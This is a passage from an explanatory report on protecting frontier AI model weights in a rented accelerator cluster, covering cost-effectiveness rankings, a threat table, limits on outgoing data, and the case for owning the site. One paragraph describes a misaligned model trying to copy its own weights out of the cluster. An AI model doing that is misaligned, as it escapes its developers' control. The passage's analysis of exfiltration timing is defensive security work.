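In July 2026, a group led by researchers from RAND and the security company Irregular published *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the whole field. The group started with five scoping interviews, then held a workshop at which 14 experts, half of them from industry, rated projects for importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take.

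Confidential computing came fourth in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy, sharing of information about threats, and rules for what AI agents may do. But it had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects whose scores appear in the paper, at 0.02. Protocols for auditing AI companies scored 1.74. The formula was:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

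A low score can therefore mean that a project is hard, that many others are already working on it, or both. It is little help in deciding whether one laboratory should pay for confidential computing on its own cluster.

The importance ranking is fragile too. The researchers converted the experts' marks from 1 to 5 into a scale on which a 4 was worth 10 points and a 5 was worth 100. Confidential computing's average of 42.73 would result from four of eleven experts giving it a 5 and the other seven a 4. One more 5 would have put it first, and one fewer would have dropped it to tenth. The experts' unusually close agreement that it was important is a firmer finding than its rank.

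Gekker and colleagues note that most work on confidential computing concerns inference, although training involves equally sensitive material. They also report that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models, and that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators.

### A cluster rented for three years

Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 accelerators on one site for three years, at the $2 an hour assumed earlier:

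100,000 × 24 hours × 365 days × 3 years × $2 ≈ $5.3 billion

Suppose also that it obtains every term discussed so far. It holds the master key, only vetted local staff operate the machines, the contract names the site, and no other customer uses the hardware. The chips have a confidential mode, and the laboratory's own key service releases keys only to servers that pass attestation.

| Threat | What helps | What does not | What remains |
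|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | Attestation before key release; a limit on outgoing data | Staff and location terms | Stolen laboratory passwords; flaws in the training software |
| Bribed technician | Confidential mode; witnessed repairs; destruction of old drives | The master key, once the weights are in memory | Physical attacks on a running server |
| Provider administrator | Hosts without logins; confidential mode; a scheduler run by the laboratory | Location and exclusivity | The power to stop the run; hidden changes to approved software |
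| Co-tenant | Exclusive servers, storage and NVLink networks; clean firmware at handover | Staff and location terms | A control plane shared with other customers |
| Host government | Choice of country; a key service abroad; the provider's duty to challenge orders | Exclusivity; local staff, who must obey local law | Seizure, shutdown, and physical attacks without a time limit |
| Tampered firmware | Attestation against the laboratory's own list; notice of every change | The master key; location; exclusivity | A malicious version that the chip maker has signed |
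| Laboratory's own staff | A limit on outgoing data, if somebody else controls it | Nearly every restriction on the provider | Most of the risk |

The limit on outgoing data appears twice because it does not depend on how a thief got in. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that weights are easier to defend than ideas, since nobody can memorise terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, the two-terabyte model from the earlier example leaves in 27 minutes. If the hardware at the boundary could send only one megabyte a second, the same theft would take much longer:

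2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

A thief could shorten the transfer by rounding each weight to four bits, which often leaves a usable model. That version is 500 gigabytes and would take about six days to send. The laboratory therefore also has to watch for a steady stream of unexplained outgoing data.

The limit must apply to every exit, including the separate network that technicians use to manage servers. Under this limit, the laboratory's 14-terabyte backup checkpoint would take 162 days to send, so staff would have to carry it out on encrypted drives. A run spread over several campuses might be impossible, because the campuses exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not solve it.

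Confidential mode and witnessed repairs together protect well against a bribed technician or a provider administrator. A thief would probably need to compromise people at both companies or break the chip's protection.

The last threat in the table includes AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues describe a distinct kind of insider, a misaligned model that tries to copy its own weights out of the cluster, and expect many of the same defences to work against it. Such a model would already be running inside the protected environment, so encryption designed to keep the provider out would not stop it.

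### What changes at this size

At the rates assumed earlier, the cluster would have more than 50,000 failures in three years, and technicians would replace about five parts a day. Having someone watch these repairs for security would be cheap compared with the rent. At two hours a repair, the laboratory would need ten hours of observation a day. Keeping one observer on site around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $1 million, against annual rent of about $1.75 billion.

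Remote debugging is harder to supervise. When a run hangs because of a fault in the network or in a chip's firmware, only the provider's or chip maker's engineers may understand the cause. They will want logs, memory dumps and timing data, and confidential mode blocks some of the tools that collect them. The laboratory can reserve 1,000 accelerators as a test cluster with dummy weights, for about $17.5 million a year in rent. For faults that appear only when the whole cluster is working, it can pause the real run, load random numbers in place of the model and let the engineers examine everything. Each hour of the pause costs $200,000.

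A two-person rule also makes it harder to find enough staff. Keeping one pair on duty around the clock takes about ten people, so a site that needs ten pairs at once needs about 100 vetted people. The draft SL5 standard warns that private vetting has inherent limits and that laboratories may need government help. A US-person requirement in the contract shrinks the pool further, and a campus far from a large city may not find enough qualified people. The provider could then leave posts empty, which slows repairs, or lower its standards. A laboratory would do better to ask for strict vetting in the few rooms where people can touch servers and storage than for moderate vetting across the whole campus.

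The key service becomes a single point of failure. With 47 failures a day, one occurs about every half hour. If the key service is down when a replacement server needs a key, the entire run may stop, and the idle cluster costs $200,000 an hour. Engineers will be tempted to let servers already in the run pass keys to their replacements. That keeps the run going, but the laboratory can then no longer end access by switching off its key service. A reasonable compromise is to let the cluster run without the service for a fixed period, such as six hours, and refuse new servers after that.

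Finally, some of the chips may have no suitable confidential mode. A customer that rents Grace Blackwell racks at the end of 2026 would still have them at the end of 2029, unless the contract lets it exchange them for Vera Rubin racks. Without that mode, the laboratory depends on the provider's login restrictions and on its own control of the operating system. Mixing old and new racks in one run adds little protection, because the unprotected servers may receive the whole model. Even with newer hardware, customers must validate attestation reports, and 84% of respondents had trouble doing so in a survey of organisations that VentureBeat cites.

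### Owning the site

A laboratory that owns its building and machines can remove several parties from the table. It hires the guards and technicians, decides which firmware to install, and has no landlord or cloud company whose creditors might intervene. It can also plan shielding, entrances and network exits before construction starts. This is a strong reason for a laboratory that wants SL5 to build, because many of the draft standard's requirements take years to prepare and are very hard to add later.

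The usual reply is that ownership moves the insider problem to the laboratory. Staff would still have to replace five parts a day and run the control plane. The laboratory would recruit them from the same labour market as the cloud companies, under the same employment law, and with less experience of running data centres. Owning its data centres did not protect Google from Linwei Ding, an employee convicted of stealing its AI secrets.

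Renting a cluster can even protect a laboratory from its own employees. When the provider controls the building and the network exits while the laboratory controls the keys, a thief inside either company has to get past the other company's controls. A laboratory employee also cannot erase the provider's logs to hide a theft. A laboratory that owns its cluster and puts the keys, machines and logs under one management loses this separation, and one senior person may be able to override all the controls.

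The danger raised in the reply is real, but an owner can create the same separation deliberately by requiring two people from different departments to approve any movement of weights, and by hiring an outside company to operate the limit on outgoing data and store the logs. Ownership reduces risk only if fewer people end up with access than before, so a laboratory should compare the two numbers before it builds. The laboratory would still depend on the chip makers for firmware and on the government of the territory where it built.
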